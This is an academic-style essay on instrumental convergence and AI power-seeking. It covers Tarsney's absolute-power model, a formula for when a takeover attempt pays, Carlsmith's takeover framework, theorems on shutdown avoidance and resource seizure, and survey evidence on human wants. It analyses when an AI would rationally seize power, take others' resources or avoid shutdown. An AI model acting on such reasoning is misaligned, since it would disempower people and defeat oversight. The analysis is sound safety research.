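An agent with absolute power can bring about any dish with certainty, or any lottery over the dishes. Its set of lotteries contains every other set, so we no longer have to compare vetoes with boosts. The easily pleased agent and the hard-to-please agent both have an expected utility of 1. As Tarsney points out, this is the most any expected utility maximizer can have, whatever its goals, so no other position could be better.

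The easily pleased agent, though, already had an expected utility of 1 with the veto, so absolute power adds nothing. The hard-to-please agent gains 0.4 in expected utility from absolute power even if it already has the boost. Every agent in the model ranks absolute power at least as high as the alternatives, but the agents differ greatly in how much they would give up to get it.

Nobody is likely to achieve absolute power, but near-absolute power is almost as attractive. If an agent could bring about any dish with a probability of 99 per cent, its expected utility would be at least 0.99. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may predict much about AI systems with a real chance of near-absolute power, unless their prospects without it are already very good or seeking it has very serious downsides. It may predict little about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful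 people have nothing close to absolute power, and where seeking more is risky and rules out things such as a quiet private life.

Absolute power in this sense need not come at anyone's expense. Tarsney gives the example of several friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would have absolute power if the others always deferred. An agent can therefore prefer having absolute power without preferring to seize it.

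### When an attempt is worth making

The model shows that an agent would like to have absolute power, but it doesn't show that the agent should try to get it. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from Tarsney.

Suppose that success is worth 1 to the agent, failure is worth $f$, and the attempt costs $c$ whether or not it succeeds. If the agent makes no attempt, it gets its fallback value $v$. With a chance of success $p$, and $f$ less than 1, trying pays if

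$$p+(1-p)f-c>v,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p>\frac{v+c-f}{1-f}$$

If making the attempt doesn't itself reduce the payoff and failure is worth 0, the threshold is $v$. The table also shows the threshold if the attempt reduces the payoff by a hundredth of the value of success, or if failure is worth −1, as far below 0 as success is above it.

| Fallback value $v$ | Threshold with $f=0$, $c=0$ | With $f=0$, $c=0.01$ | With $f=-1$, $c=0$ |
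|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | Never pays | 0.9995 |
| 1 | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |

An agent with a fallback of 0.2 should try to seize power if it has more than a 20% chance of success and nothing else to lose. With a fallback of 0.9, it needs more than a 90% chance. At 0.999, it needs more than a 99.9% chance, and even a very small penalty for trying makes the attempt a mistake. The owner of a perfect genie can already get its best outcome for certain, so its fallback is 1 and it has no reason to try.

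Material plenty raises $v$, but how much depends on the goal. A pie-lover with unlimited apples and ovens might have a $v$ of 0.999. The fisherman's wife in the Grimms' tale might still be at 0.2 in her stone palace, because by then she wants rank. With a revocable genie, $v$ depends on how likely the owner is to keep it. An owner who has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the genie, and would get nothing without it, has a $v$ of 0.9. If a failed attempt to make ownership permanent would also leave the owner with nothing, the attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent.

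If an attempt to seize power cannot fail and has no downside, every agent with $v$ below 1 gains from it. The gain is 0.8 for an agent with $v = 0.2$ and only 0.001 for one with $v = 0.999$, but an expected utility maximizer would make the attempt in both cases. The seven steps of the genie argument assume such an attempt, so if the agent is already well off, a small risk or downside could overturn their conclusion.

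### How easy, by what route, and instead of what

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith analyses the incentives similarly in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). A rational AI will attempt a takeover only if it prefers its best takeover plan to its best peaceful alternative. Carlsmith identifies five factors in this choice: how satisfied the AI is with the peaceful alternative, how much it values the world it would control, how much it dislikes what it must do to take over, how likely it is to succeed, and how much it dislikes failing.

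The formula above covers most of these factors. Satisfaction with the alternative is $v$, the probability of success is $p$, and aversion to failure lowers $f$. Inhibition, Carlsmith's term for a reluctance to do things like lie or kill, acts like the cost $c$. In the earlier pie example, where taking control of the neighbours was certain to work, the weight on their freedom played the same role.

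The formula leaves out some conditions that must hold for it to apply. The AI has to choose its actions by planning, consider a takeover among its plans, and care about some outcome far enough ahead for a takeover to help. Conquering the world doesn't help someone get coffee within five minutes if the conquest takes longer than that. A genie removes the delay because it grants wishes at once.

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith applies the framework to an employee who could try to steal from her company by hacking its payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but would then have to live abroad under a false name. If we give living abroad with the money a value of 1 and getting caught a value of 0, she should try only if the value of her present life plus the weight she gives to her dislike of lying and stealing is less than 0.5. An employee who likes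 her job might refuse even though the money would be very useful to her.

Carlsmith thinks the traditional argument about AI takeover avoids such calculations by imagining an AI that could take over very easily and in many different ways. If success is almost certain, the AI needn't worry about failure. If there are many routes, it can probably find one that its inhibitions don't rule out. For example, an AI that refuses to kill might find a method that doesn't count as killing by its own definition. Then $p$ is close to 1 and $c$ is close to 0, so the AI should take over if $v$ is even slightly below 1. This conclusion requires only a very weak form of instrumental convergence.

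The conclusion becomes much less secure once a takeover is difficult or the routes are few. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to spend the next week with their family and also to make a single paperclip. Taking over the world would let them check the paperclip repeatedly, but it would also mean a month away from home. They may well prefer to stay with their family and be slightly less sure about the paperclip. Success may also be worth less than it seems. A person might be glad to be handed a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but have no use for one they could take only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. Success in the formula would then need a value below 1, perhaps below $v$.

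Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI would be able to take over easily if AI abilities grew extremely fast. He doesn't regard this as obvious, because many slightly weaker AI systems would already exist, and people could use some of them to restrict the new one. He is less optimistic about a situation in which several AI systems could take over together. How easy a takeover would be depends on what everyone else is able to do, so we can't settle these questions by examining the agent's goals.

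### Do random desires favour power?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also supposes that an agent's desires are drawn at random, but he reaches a more sceptical conclusion. His agent is a superintelligence called Sia. He assumes that each way the world could be is equally likely to satisfy her, and that knowing how much she likes one doesn't help predict how much she likes another. For any two options in a one-off decision, she is then equally likely to prefer either one. With more than two options, or a series of decisions, Gallow finds only three biases. Sia somewhat favours options that leave less to chance, options that preserve her present desires, and options that lead to more choices later.

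He thinks these biases fall well short of a drive towards survival or resources. In one illustration, Sia chooses three options about 38, 33 and 29 per cent of the time, so she probably won't choose even the most likely one. A bias towards further choices can even endanger her. Suppose she can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Many different futures begin with a round of roulette and only one begins with the safe option, so random desires make her more likely to play.

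Gallow and Tarsney disagree partly because they count outcomes differently. Gallow counts what the agent did to bring about an outcome as part of that outcome. Pie baked at home and pie obtained by subduing the neighbors are then different outcomes, and Sia may care about the difference. After a takeover, an agent can no longer have pie without having subdued the neighbors, so the takeover doesn't offer everything the peaceful option did, and Proposition 1 doesn't apply. Strictly speaking, the agent hasn't gained absolute power either, because there is an outcome it can't bring about. Tarsney notes that absolute power may be impossible if we distinguish outcomes finely enough.

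But Gallow's third bias can be strong. In another of his examples, Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when she takes one. With ten prizes, the first is her favourite only one time in ten, so she waits nine times in ten. With a hundred, she waits 99 times in a hundred. If near-absolute power led to a vast number of futures and the alternative led to only a few, the same bias would strongly favour power. Gallow would reply that we can't assume Sia faces this choice. The peaceful alternative may also lead to a vast number of futures, and a world without other agents might give her fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on us.

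Like Thorstad, Gallow separates what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him with his goals, but he won't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. We also can't assume that the costs of gaining power would be low for a superintelligence. A cost is something the agent doesn't want, so calling the costs low assumes something about its desires. This is a fair criticism of any argument that goes straight from the value of absolute power to an attempt to get it. The formula avoids the mistake only because it contains $c$, and the theory of rational choice doesn't determine how large $c$ is.

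### What most reward functions reward

Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), before Tarsney's work, and most later formal work on power-seeking builds on it. Their agent moves between the states of a small world, such as the positions in a video game, and a reward function gives each state a number. They measure the power of a state by the best reward the agent could secure from it, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, because the better of two random numbers is higher on average than one alone. Suppose that going right leads to matching copies of all the places that going left leads to, plus some others. For every reward function that makes left the better choice, swapping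 the rewards of the matching places gives one that makes right better. So among all the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states, at least as many favour right as left. The main theorem applies this reasoning to agents that maximize their average reward over the long run, and it implies that most reward functions lead them towards larger sets of places to settle. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so avoiding it is best under most reward functions.

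Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raised five challenges to results of this kind. In his 2026 paper, he argues that the theorem doesn't support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, his name for the claim that the case for catastrophe needs. Keeping options open in a video game is very different from disempowering humanity, and an agent may avoid a dead end without having any interest in controlling anyone.

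Turner and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their theorem concerns agents that behave optimally in small worlds they can fully observe, whereas even superhuman systems are rarely optimal in complex ones. It counts every reassignment of rewards equally, although designers try to choose good reward functions rather than picking them at random. Turner and colleagues add that nobody yet understands formally when agents that seek power, as the paper defines it, take it from others. They still expect the main conclusions to generalize, and conjecture that optimal agents that give enough weight to the future will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

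Tarsney's model meets some of these criticisms. It doesn't assume that goals take the form of rewards added up over time, and it covers absolute power, which is at least as extreme as anything in Thorstad's claim. But it also relies on random goals, and Tarsney says he has given no reason to think the goals of actual AI systems will be anything like random. Carlsmith's 2024 framework includes a comparison he credits to Ben Garfinkel. Most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but it doesn't follow that a particular car won't work, because somebody put its parts together on purpose.

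The main disagreement is over whether AI developers can do the same for goals. Thorstad accepts that AI systems will have some goals we didn't intend, but thinks it would take a much larger error to produce an agent that hardly minds disempowering humanity. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This suggests that a system can understand more than the literal wording of its goal, but it is weak evidence about what the system would do with a real opportunity, since GPT-4o only had to answer a question.

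### Agents that dislike power

Some agents might object to power in itself, or to seeking it. Tarsney leaves such preferences out of his model. If it included them, he notes, no form of power could be absolutely convergent, because a randomly chosen agent might dislike it enough to refuse it. He thinks weak and strict convergence could still hold. If we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, we have no more reason to expect it to dislike power than to like it, so the two should roughly cancel out across agents.

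This may be right, but it makes the fallback value even more important. Suppose that a takeover is free and certain to succeed, and that agents' liking for power is spread evenly between -0.05 and 0.05, with negative values meaning distaste. If their fallback is 0.2, all of them take power, because even the strongest distaste is small next to a gain of 0.8. If their fallback is 0.999, the gain is only 0.001, and the 49 per cent of agents whose distaste is greater than that refuse. Power is still strictly convergent, since 51 per cent accept, but predicting that an agent will take power is only slightly more accurate than tossing a coin.

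The cancelling also depends on our knowing nothing about the agent. We know something about people, and developers know something about the AI systems they train, though less than they would like. If most agents in a population dislike ruling others and have a fallback near 1, hardly any of them will seize power, even when they could do so without effort or risk.

### Whether power can be laid down

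The claim that more power is never worse assumes that an agent can ignore the power it doesn't want. An agent in the café with three dishes can order pie as if bread weren't on the menu. Power over other people may be harder to ignore. Gallow points out that a longer list of options takes more effort to consider, and that having more options than others can cause resentment and damage relationships. If an agent wants a friend who is free to leave, and that freedom must not depend on the agent's permission, then it can't get such a friend by gaining total control and promising not to use it.

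A defender of the model can reply that an agent with absolute power could give it up. It could destroy the genie and, if it has power over minds, make everyone forget that the genie ever existed. In this way it could bring about almost any future it might have had without the power. But unless it could also change the past, it would still have held the power. That might matter a great deal to an agent that cares about how it treats others, though not to one that cares only about pie.

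The agent must also trust its later self. Tarsney assumes that agents are certain their utilities won't change and that they will go on maximizing expected utility. A person who expects power to change them can't assume this, and might reasonably refuse a genie they would use well today because they don't know what they would wish for in ten years.

Other people's expectations can also make an extra option harmful. Gallow describes a case in which Sia wants only paperclips. A predictor that is never wrong has already given her 100 paperclips if it foresaw that she would later hand one back, and none otherwise. If she learns the prediction beforehand, she will have no reason to hand one back, so she can expect to end up with nothing. On one standard theory of rational choice, she should give up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant, after which she will hand one back and finish with nine. She does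 better without the information, even though it was free, because what she got depended on what she was going to do.

Power can also make its owner's existing options worse because of how other people react to it. A neighbour who knows that an agent could take over the street may attack first, or may stop selling it apples. Both reactions reduce the value of the power even if the agent never meant to use it, and an agent with a good fallback may prefer not to have a genie that everyone knows about. In Tarsney's trees, chance events have fixed probabilities, and one position includes another only if gaining the extra options doesn't make the old ones worse.

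## Model worlds with scarce and with plentiful resources

An agent can gain power without taking any from others. A farmer who digs a well on her own land can do more than before without limiting what her neighbours can do. If she diverts the stream they all use, she gains at their expense. The genie argument is alarming only if the agent gains power in this second way. Two model worlds help to show when that happens. In one, an agent can carry resources away from any place and use them elsewhere. In the other, it can't reach the place where people live.

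### A universe of regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns Omohundro's argument about AI drives into a mathematical model. The model's universe consists of a finite number of regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides a pool of resources among the regions. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it puts there, and its actions may use up, preserve or produce resources. Anything that widens the agent's choice of actions can count as a resource, including energy, technology and the means of space travel.

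When the agent stops, it gives the final state $s_i$ of each region a utility and adds these up:

$$U(s)=\sum_i U_i(s_i)$$

The agent follows whichever strategy makes this total highest. It is indifferent to a region if $U_i$ is the same whatever happens there. A "cheap lunch" is a course of action in one region that eventually returns the resources it uses and yields extra. Solar panels are an example, because they eventually produce more energy than it took to make them.

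Suppose that the agent is indifferent to region B. According to the paper's second theorem, every optimal strategy takes resources from B if three conditions hold:

1. B offers a cheap lunch, and the agent can spare whatever it needs to get it.
2. The lunch yields enough to supply some plan for the other regions.
3. That plan achieves more in the other regions than the agent could achieve there without resources from B.

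The proof is that whatever happens in B adds the same amount to total utility, so only the results elsewhere can affect the choice. A third theorem shows that an agent that does care about B still takes resources from it if doing so gains more utility elsewhere than the difference in utility between the best and worst states of B.

The theorems guarantee only that the agent takes something. To see how much it takes, we need a more specific world.

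### Two regions with four bits each

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call their example the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means burnt. Burning a 0 or a 1 gives the agent one unit of energy and leaves a permanent X. The agent can use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but it may value them more in some regions than in others.

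These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Region A starts as 0000 and region B as 1010. People live in B and want it to stay exactly as it is. The agent has no energy at the start. It gets one point for every 1 in A and $w$ points for every 1 in B.

Let $w$ be zero, so that the agent is indifferent to B. If it leaves B alone, it has to burn two bits in A to turn the other two into 1s, and it scores 2. If it burns all four bits in B, it can turn all four bits in A into 1s and score 4. The agent therefore burns all of B to gain two points, even though it has nothing against the people there.

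A positive weight on B changes the best strategy, as the table shows.

| Weight $w$ on each 1 in B | Final state of A | Final state of B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 1111 | XXXX | $4$ |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | 111X | 1X1X | $3+2w$ |
| Above 1 | 1XXX | 1111 | $1+4w$ |

The people in B don't get what they want in any of these cases. When $w$ is above 1, the agent burns bits in A for the benefit of B, but it still overwrites the 0s that the people wanted to keep. Benson-Tilsen and Soares draw a similar lesson from their own version, that an agent reshapes the regions it cares about to suit its own values and uses the rest as fuel.

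In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad objects that human designers would choose the weights and could give the human region a large one. Resources would then flow towards people, which doesn't sound like a catastrophe. The table supports him on the direction of the flow, but a large weight on the wrong feature of B doesn't protect its inhabitants. If the agent instead got $v$ points for leaving B exactly as it was, it would do so whenever $v$ was above 2. The designers must therefore also get the agent to value what the people in B value.

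Thorstad also finds the theorems unsurprising. As an example, he writes that he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that the results will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The model is still useful because the conditions under which the agent takes resources are explicit, so we can see what happens when one fails.

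### When there is plenty elsewhere

If the world also has a third region, C, containing a hundred bits that nobody cares about, the agent can burn four bits in C, fill A with 1s and score the maximum of 4 without touching B. The energy in B can no longer improve the agent's score, so the third condition fails.

This makes B much safer, though not perfectly safe. If the agent is indifferent to B, it loses nothing by burning B as well, and it might do so for no particular reason. But any preference for leaving B alone, however slight, is now enough to protect it, so $v$ only has to be above 0, whereas it had to be above 2 without C.

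Whether C counts as plenty depends on how much the agent wants. Suppose that A has a thousand 0s instead of four. The agent can turn 550 of them into 1s by burning the other 450 and everything in C. If it burns B too, it can reach 552, so B is again worth two points as fuel, even though there is far more fuel elsewhere.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use this reasoning against the suggestion that powerful AI systems would leave Earth alone because space has much more energy. An AI might build its computers in the asteroid belt and still strip Earth of its resources. It would leave Earth alone only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded, which they think unlikely. Each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about 100 million joules of chemical energy in living matter.

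Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Earth intercepts about half a billionth of the Sun's light. He writes that asking a superintelligence to let that light through is like asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, and Arnault would say no. The comparison shows that being rich doesn't make someone generous. It is less helpful for thinking about seizure, because Arnault doesn't take $77 from strangers either. The gain is so small that even a slight risk or scruple would stop him.

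### A universe cut in two

Alex Turner, who was first author on the 2021 theorem about reward functions, describes a universe in which the AI cannot take anything from people. In the blog post *A world in which the alignment problem seems lower-stakes*, humans live in the left half of the universe and the AI in the right half. People choose the AI's utility function once, at the start. After that, the two halves cannot affect or communicate with each other.

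The AI may care about both halves. Its utility is then

$$U=U_{\text{left}}+U_{\text{right}}$$

but its actions can change only $U_{\text{right}}$. The left half contributes a fixed amount, whatever the AI does. An AI that would love to turn every human being into paperclips therefore has no reason to make plans against them, because no plan could succeed.

In terms of the universe of regions, the first condition fails because the AI cannot act in the human region at all, so there is no cheap lunch for it there. The AI may have the same bad goals as before and the same skill at pursuing them, but it no longer endangers people, because the danger depended on a connection between the two halves. This protection is stronger than the one plenty gave region B, which required the agent to have limited wants and at least a slight preference for leaving B alone.

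Turner assumes the AI judges each action by its effects. He sets aside AIs that reason differently and might commit in advance to making things bad by human standards unless the human half turned out as they wished. He also says the example is contrived and that he isn't proposing to build anything like it.

One reader pointed out that an AI on its own could still want to survive, improve its technology and gather resources. It would be seeking power in Tarsney's sense, but without leaving anyone else with less. Another reader objected that complete separation prevents people from watching the AI and correcting it. If they specified its goals wrongly, they would probably end up with a worthless right half. Turner accepts that it would still be hard to get the AI to do anything good, and claims only that an AI that can't kill you is less dangerous than one that can.

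### What plenty leaves to want

A genie that provides plenty of material goods is like region C with an endless supply of bits. If its owner's wants for goods are limited, the genie has no reason to take anyone else's. But it still shares its half of the universe with other people, and it may have three other reasons to seek power over them.

The agent may be afraid of losing the genie. This is Hobbes's concern with security, and the model of regions leaves it out almost completely. Benson-Tilsen and Soares place their agent outside the universe it acts on, so nobody can rob or destroy it. They say they could represent the agent's death as a state of some region in which the agent loses all its useful actions, but they consider this makeshift.

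According to step 5 of the genie argument, only complete control over other people could reduce this risk to zero. Turner's universe is a counterexample. If the genie can grant such a wish, the owner could ask to live with it in a separate half that nobody else can reach. It would then be as safe as an absolute ruler without ruling anybody. Separation would not suit every owner, since some want things that only other people can give them, but a pie-lover wants nothing of the kind. (If other people had the right to take the genie back, leaving with it would still be a way of seizing power from them.)

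The owner may also want something that only one party can have, such as the rank that the fisherman's wife wanted once she had her palace. Unlimited material goods would let the owner have more palaces than anyone else, as long as nobody else had a genie, but they can't determine who gives orders to whom.

A result by Jacob Stavrianos, whom Turner mentored, helps explain why power over such things is scarce. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021) defines a player's power as the best result the player could expect given how everyone else plays, averaged over the goals the player might have. In constant-sum games, the players' results always add up to the same number, so one player's gain is another's loss. Stavrianos proves that the players' power in these games adds up to at least that number, and to exactly that number when everyone plays as well as possible against everyone else.

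Chess is a simple example if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. Two beginners can't both win, but each could win by playing perfectly against the other's clumsy moves. Each therefore has a power of 1, for a total of 2. As they improve, they make fewer mistakes for the other to exploit, and the total falls to zero once neither could do any better. Similarly, an unskilled emperor with unskilled rivals may feel that everyone has a chance at the throne, but once all of them are skilled, one person's chance comes at the expense of the others.

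The owner's third reason is that other people may have conflicting wishes about the same thing. Suppose Ann wants a valley to stay dry and Ben wants to turn it into a lake. Giving each of them a million apples doesn't resolve the conflict. A second valley might if either would accept it, but not if both care about this particular one. Caring about something Ben can change is enough to make Ann want power over him, even if she isn't greedy, frightened or ambitious.

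### Two genies and one pizza

Suppose Ann and Ben each have a perfect genie, and Ann wishes for a dry valley while Ben wishes for a lake in it. Granting both wishes would require the probability of a lake to be both 0 and 1, so one wish must fail, and the genie that fails isn't perfect. Two agents with conflicting wishes therefore can't both have absolute power. If Ben had also wanted a dry valley, both could have had every wish granted, and they might never have learned which genie was stronger.

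A rule about conflicts would decide whose wish wins, but at least one genie would then be less than perfect. If the earlier wish always wins, Ann and Ben each have a reason to wish first, and the safest first wish is that the other's genie stop working. This puts them in much the same position as the people around Hanson's ring. One of them may attack the other out of fear, even if neither cares very much about the valley.

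If each owner can veto the other's wishes, the valley stays as it is, which suits Ann but not Ben. If each genie works only on its owner's side of a border, neither owner can rule the other. But Ben will be unhappy if the valley is on Ann's side, and he may look for a way to move the border. Turner's universe avoids this because there is no way to cross between its halves, however much the inhabitants of one half care about the other.

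The friends ordering a pizza in Tarsney's example, by contrast, really do all have absolute power. They all prefer mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if anyone suggested something else, the rest would go along with it. An equally meek new friend could join without reducing anyone's power.

Each friend has absolute power only because the others would defer even if they disliked the toppings. Their shared taste explains why they don't quarrel. If one friend insisted on anchovies and another refused to eat fish, at least one of them would lose absolute power. A perfect genie would get its owner anchovies whatever the others did. Several people can therefore have the power that Tarsney describes, but two perfect genies can't be guaranteed to both work at the same time.

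Tarsney thinks that when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, power must be at least partly rivalrous, meaning that one agent's gain is another's loss. He leaves open exactly when an agent who seeks power will also try to disempower others. Stavrianos's theorem answers part of this question, for agents whose interests are completely opposed. Stavrianos suspects that if all players have identical rewards, each can have as much power as the game allows. Most people and organizations fall between these extremes. They disagree about some things, defer on others, and can often make a deal about the rest.

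### Trading instead of taking

An agent that wants what another agent has doesn't have to seize it. People have different goals, yet most of them buy their food and obey the law. Laws are useful partly because people's goals differ. Benson-Tilsen and Soares report Mark Waser's argument that cooperation and trade are also convergent instrumental goals, because they help an agent achieve almost any goal.

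Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that their agent would also trade, but only as long as it gained more that way than by force. For example, suppose that trade with the people in region B brings the agent a gain of 1 every year, and that it values each year's gain nine tenths as much as the previous year's. All the trades together are then worth 10. Seizing everything in B would bring in 12 at once, but the fight would use up 6, for a net gain of 6. The agent therefore prefers to trade.

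If the agent becomes so strong that it would lose only 1 in a fight, seizure is worth 11 and the agent stops trading. It also stops if it would still lose 6 in a fight but the people's work is worth only 0.5 a year, because trade is then worth 5. The people in B are therefore safer if they can defend themselves and if the agent needs something it would lose by conquering them.

In economics, the theory of comparative advantage gives a reason to expect that the weak will always have something to sell. Two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything, because each can concentrate on what it gives up least to produce. But the theory compares trading only with being left alone, so it doesn't show that a stronger agent would gain more from trade than from robbery. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which were sent to the glue factory when cars arrived.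 A region's inhabitants may do useful work and still be worth less to a stronger agent than the land they live on.

Katja Grace (2023) disputes the reasoning behind a common saying in arguments about advanced AI, that we don't trade with ants. The saying implies that the strong have no reason to negotiate when they can steal, which she thinks is broadly wrong. Ants can't bargain with us even where their work would be useful, whereas people and AI systems can talk to each other. This difference helps people only while they have something to offer, and a very advanced AI might have less use for people than people would have for ants that could talk.

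Fear can also prevent trade that would benefit everyone. In an earlier abstract of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that humans and AI systems with goals of their own are by default in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other side does, each does best to disempower or destroy it permanently, although such a conflict would greatly harm both. They propose giving AI systems some of the legal rights companies have, so that the systems can make contracts, own property and sue for damages. The two sides could then make many small deals, and each would have a reason to keep the peace so that the deals could continue.

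This addresses fear as well as greed, since a side that profits from peace has less reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein call their proposal "not a panacea", and catastrophic conflict could still arise in many ways. One difficulty is that contracts normally rely on a court that can enforce them against either party. If an AI could ignore the court, people would be safe only while it preferred making the next deal to taking everything they owned.

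Material plenty makes this problem worse in one respect, because it reduces what the agent could gain by buying goods as well as by stealing them. A pie-lover with unlimited apples has no reason to rob the orchard owner or pay him. The orchard owner could still offer company, respect or a promise to leave the genie alone, but a pie-lover with a perfect genie might need none of these from him.

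## What people want when money is no limit

Most orchard owners have nothing to fear from their neighbours, and only partly because of the police. Thorstad would refuse to rob a bank even if he could get away with it, so fear of prison can't be his reason. He admits that he sometimes bends his scruples, but he won't abandon them "even for great instrumental gain", and he thinks most people wouldn't want to rule the world either.

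If people are a fair sample of agents in general, this counts against the genie argument. But people also save, insure themselves, lock their doors and compete for promotion, whatever else they want from life, and that seems to count in its favour. To weigh the two, let $H$ be the hypothesis that capable agents tend to seek power because it is useful, and let $E$ be something we observe people doing. By Bayes' rule,

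$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}$$

The observation supports $H$ only if the last fraction is above 1. If evolution would have made people ambitious anyway, their ambition is almost as likely without $H$ as with it, so the fraction is close to 1. People's failure to try to rule the world is equally weak evidence if nobody is strong enough to do it. The most useful evidence comes from cases where some of the usual limits are missing.

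### A lottery with eight prizes

The nearest thing to a genie experiment is a survey about money. The psychologists Bain and Bongiorno (2022) questioned 7,860 people in 42 community samples on six continents for *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*. They asked each person to imagine an absolutely ideal life, achievable or not, and to choose how much money they would want in it.

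Participants chose one of eight imaginary lotteries. The smallest prize was $10,000, each prize was ten times the one before, and the top prize was $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time. Becoming very rich usually takes long hours, risky investments or crime. Bain and Bongiorno used a lottery to keep thoughts of these from affecting the answers, as Bain (2022) explains in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* They also told participants that the chance of winning was the same in every lottery.

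Bain reports in *Is modern economics built on a lie?* that fewer than 25 per cent of people picked the top prize, which someone with unlimited wants should have chosen. In 86 per cent of the countries, most people thought $10 million or less would be enough, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less.

The choices peaked between $1 million and $10 million, fell to only a few at $1 billion, and rose again at $100 billion. Reynolds (2022), in *Most of us don’t have a desire for unlimited wealth*, reports that 32 per cent of Americans and 8 per cent of Chinese participants chose the top prize in the first round of about 2,000 people. In the second round of nearly 6,000, the share ranged from 11 per cent in Russia to 39 per cent in Indonesia. The dip at $1 billion suggests that most people had a particular life in mind and estimated its price, while a minority wanted as much as they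 could get.

Members of that minority tended to be younger, to live in cities and to value power, success and independence. They weren't unusually poor or badly educated, and gender made no meaningful difference. They were more common in countries where people put more weight on the group and accept large differences in power. They were also more likely than others to say they would spend the money on social problems, although most would still have spent it on themselves. They ranked helping others no higher among their values than anyone else did.

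It is less clear what the majority's answers mean. A person whose ideal life costs $5 million could take the $100 billion and give the rest away. In Tarsney's terms, the top prize then includes all the smaller ones, and no expected utility maximizer would prefer less. Perhaps most people don't maximize expected utility, or perhaps they think a vast fortune is hard to ignore because it attracts thieves and relatives asking for money. A simpler explanation is that many participants were asked how much they wanted in an ideal life but may have answered how much they needed, so someone who chose $10 million might still accept $100 billion from a genie.

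Participants also knew that they wouldn't win anything, and a modest answer makes a better impression than a greedy one. $100 billion buys great influence, but not the right to rule a country. The survey is therefore better evidence of what people want from material plenty than of what they would ask of a perfect genie, and it shows more about their wish for goods than their wish for rank.

### After the money arrives

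Lotteries show what people do with a windfall, though one much smaller than unlimited money. The economist David Cesarini and colleagues (2017) matched Swedish lottery players to official records of their earnings. They compared players who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts, so the differences in winnings were due to luck. On average, winners worked a little less, and their annual earnings before tax were lower by about 1.1 per cent of the prize. Someone who won a million kronor therefore earned roughly 11,000 kronor a year less than they otherwise would have.

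So the typical winner kept working and did not use the prize to pursue greater wealth. But earnings are a crude measure of ambition, since they don't show whether a winner stood for office or started bullying people. The prizes were also too small to put anyone above the law.

The fisherman's wife in the Grimms' tale wanted more only after each gift, so her wants would have looked modest in Bain and Bongiorno's survey if she had answered it in her shack. The economist Richard Easterlin concluded that people's wants generally grow this way. He used a large American survey, run from 1975 to 1991, in which people marked the goods they wanted and the goods they already had on a list of ten, including a second car, a vacation home and travel. In his analysis, people wanted about two more goods than they had, and the gap stayed the same as their incomes rose.

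In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno reanalyzed the same data using all 11,865 respondents. Easterlin had used selected subsets, such as people of a certain age in a certain year. They found that people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants, and that a substantial share of people had none. Only about half said they wanted a lot of money, or a job that paid much more than average.

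Reviewers objected that ten goods can't cover everything a person might want. They have a point, because someone who owns all ten may still want a yacht. Bain replies that Easterlin's own conclusion has the same weakness, and that the questions about wealth in general avoid it. Comparing richer people with poorer ones still can't show how one person's wants change with each gift, but Swedish winners give some evidence on that. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and Cesarini (2020) found that large prizes made people more satisfied with their lives and that the effect was still there more than ten years later. If the winners' wants had grown as fast as the wife's, the effect would have faded much sooner.

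Many people don't even want as much happiness as possible. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* describes a survey of 13,000 people in 49 countries. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) Only about 15 per cent named the highest possible level of life satisfaction as their ideal. About a quarter were below the maximum but didn't wish to be happier. Step 5 of the genie argument requires an agent that isn't content with almost certain success. If many people accept less than the maximum of something they want for its own sake, they are unlikely to conquer their neighbours to be slightly more certain of getting a pie.

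### Influence and autonomy

A person who needs little money may still want to be in charge. Psychologists distinguish two things a high position can offer: influence over other people and autonomy, or freedom from their influence. Joris Lammers and colleagues compared the two in nine studies, some of them experiments, in Europe, the United States and India. People who experienced power as autonomy wanted it more, while experiencing it as influence made no such difference. Gaining autonomy also reduced people's desire for power, but gaining influence didn't.

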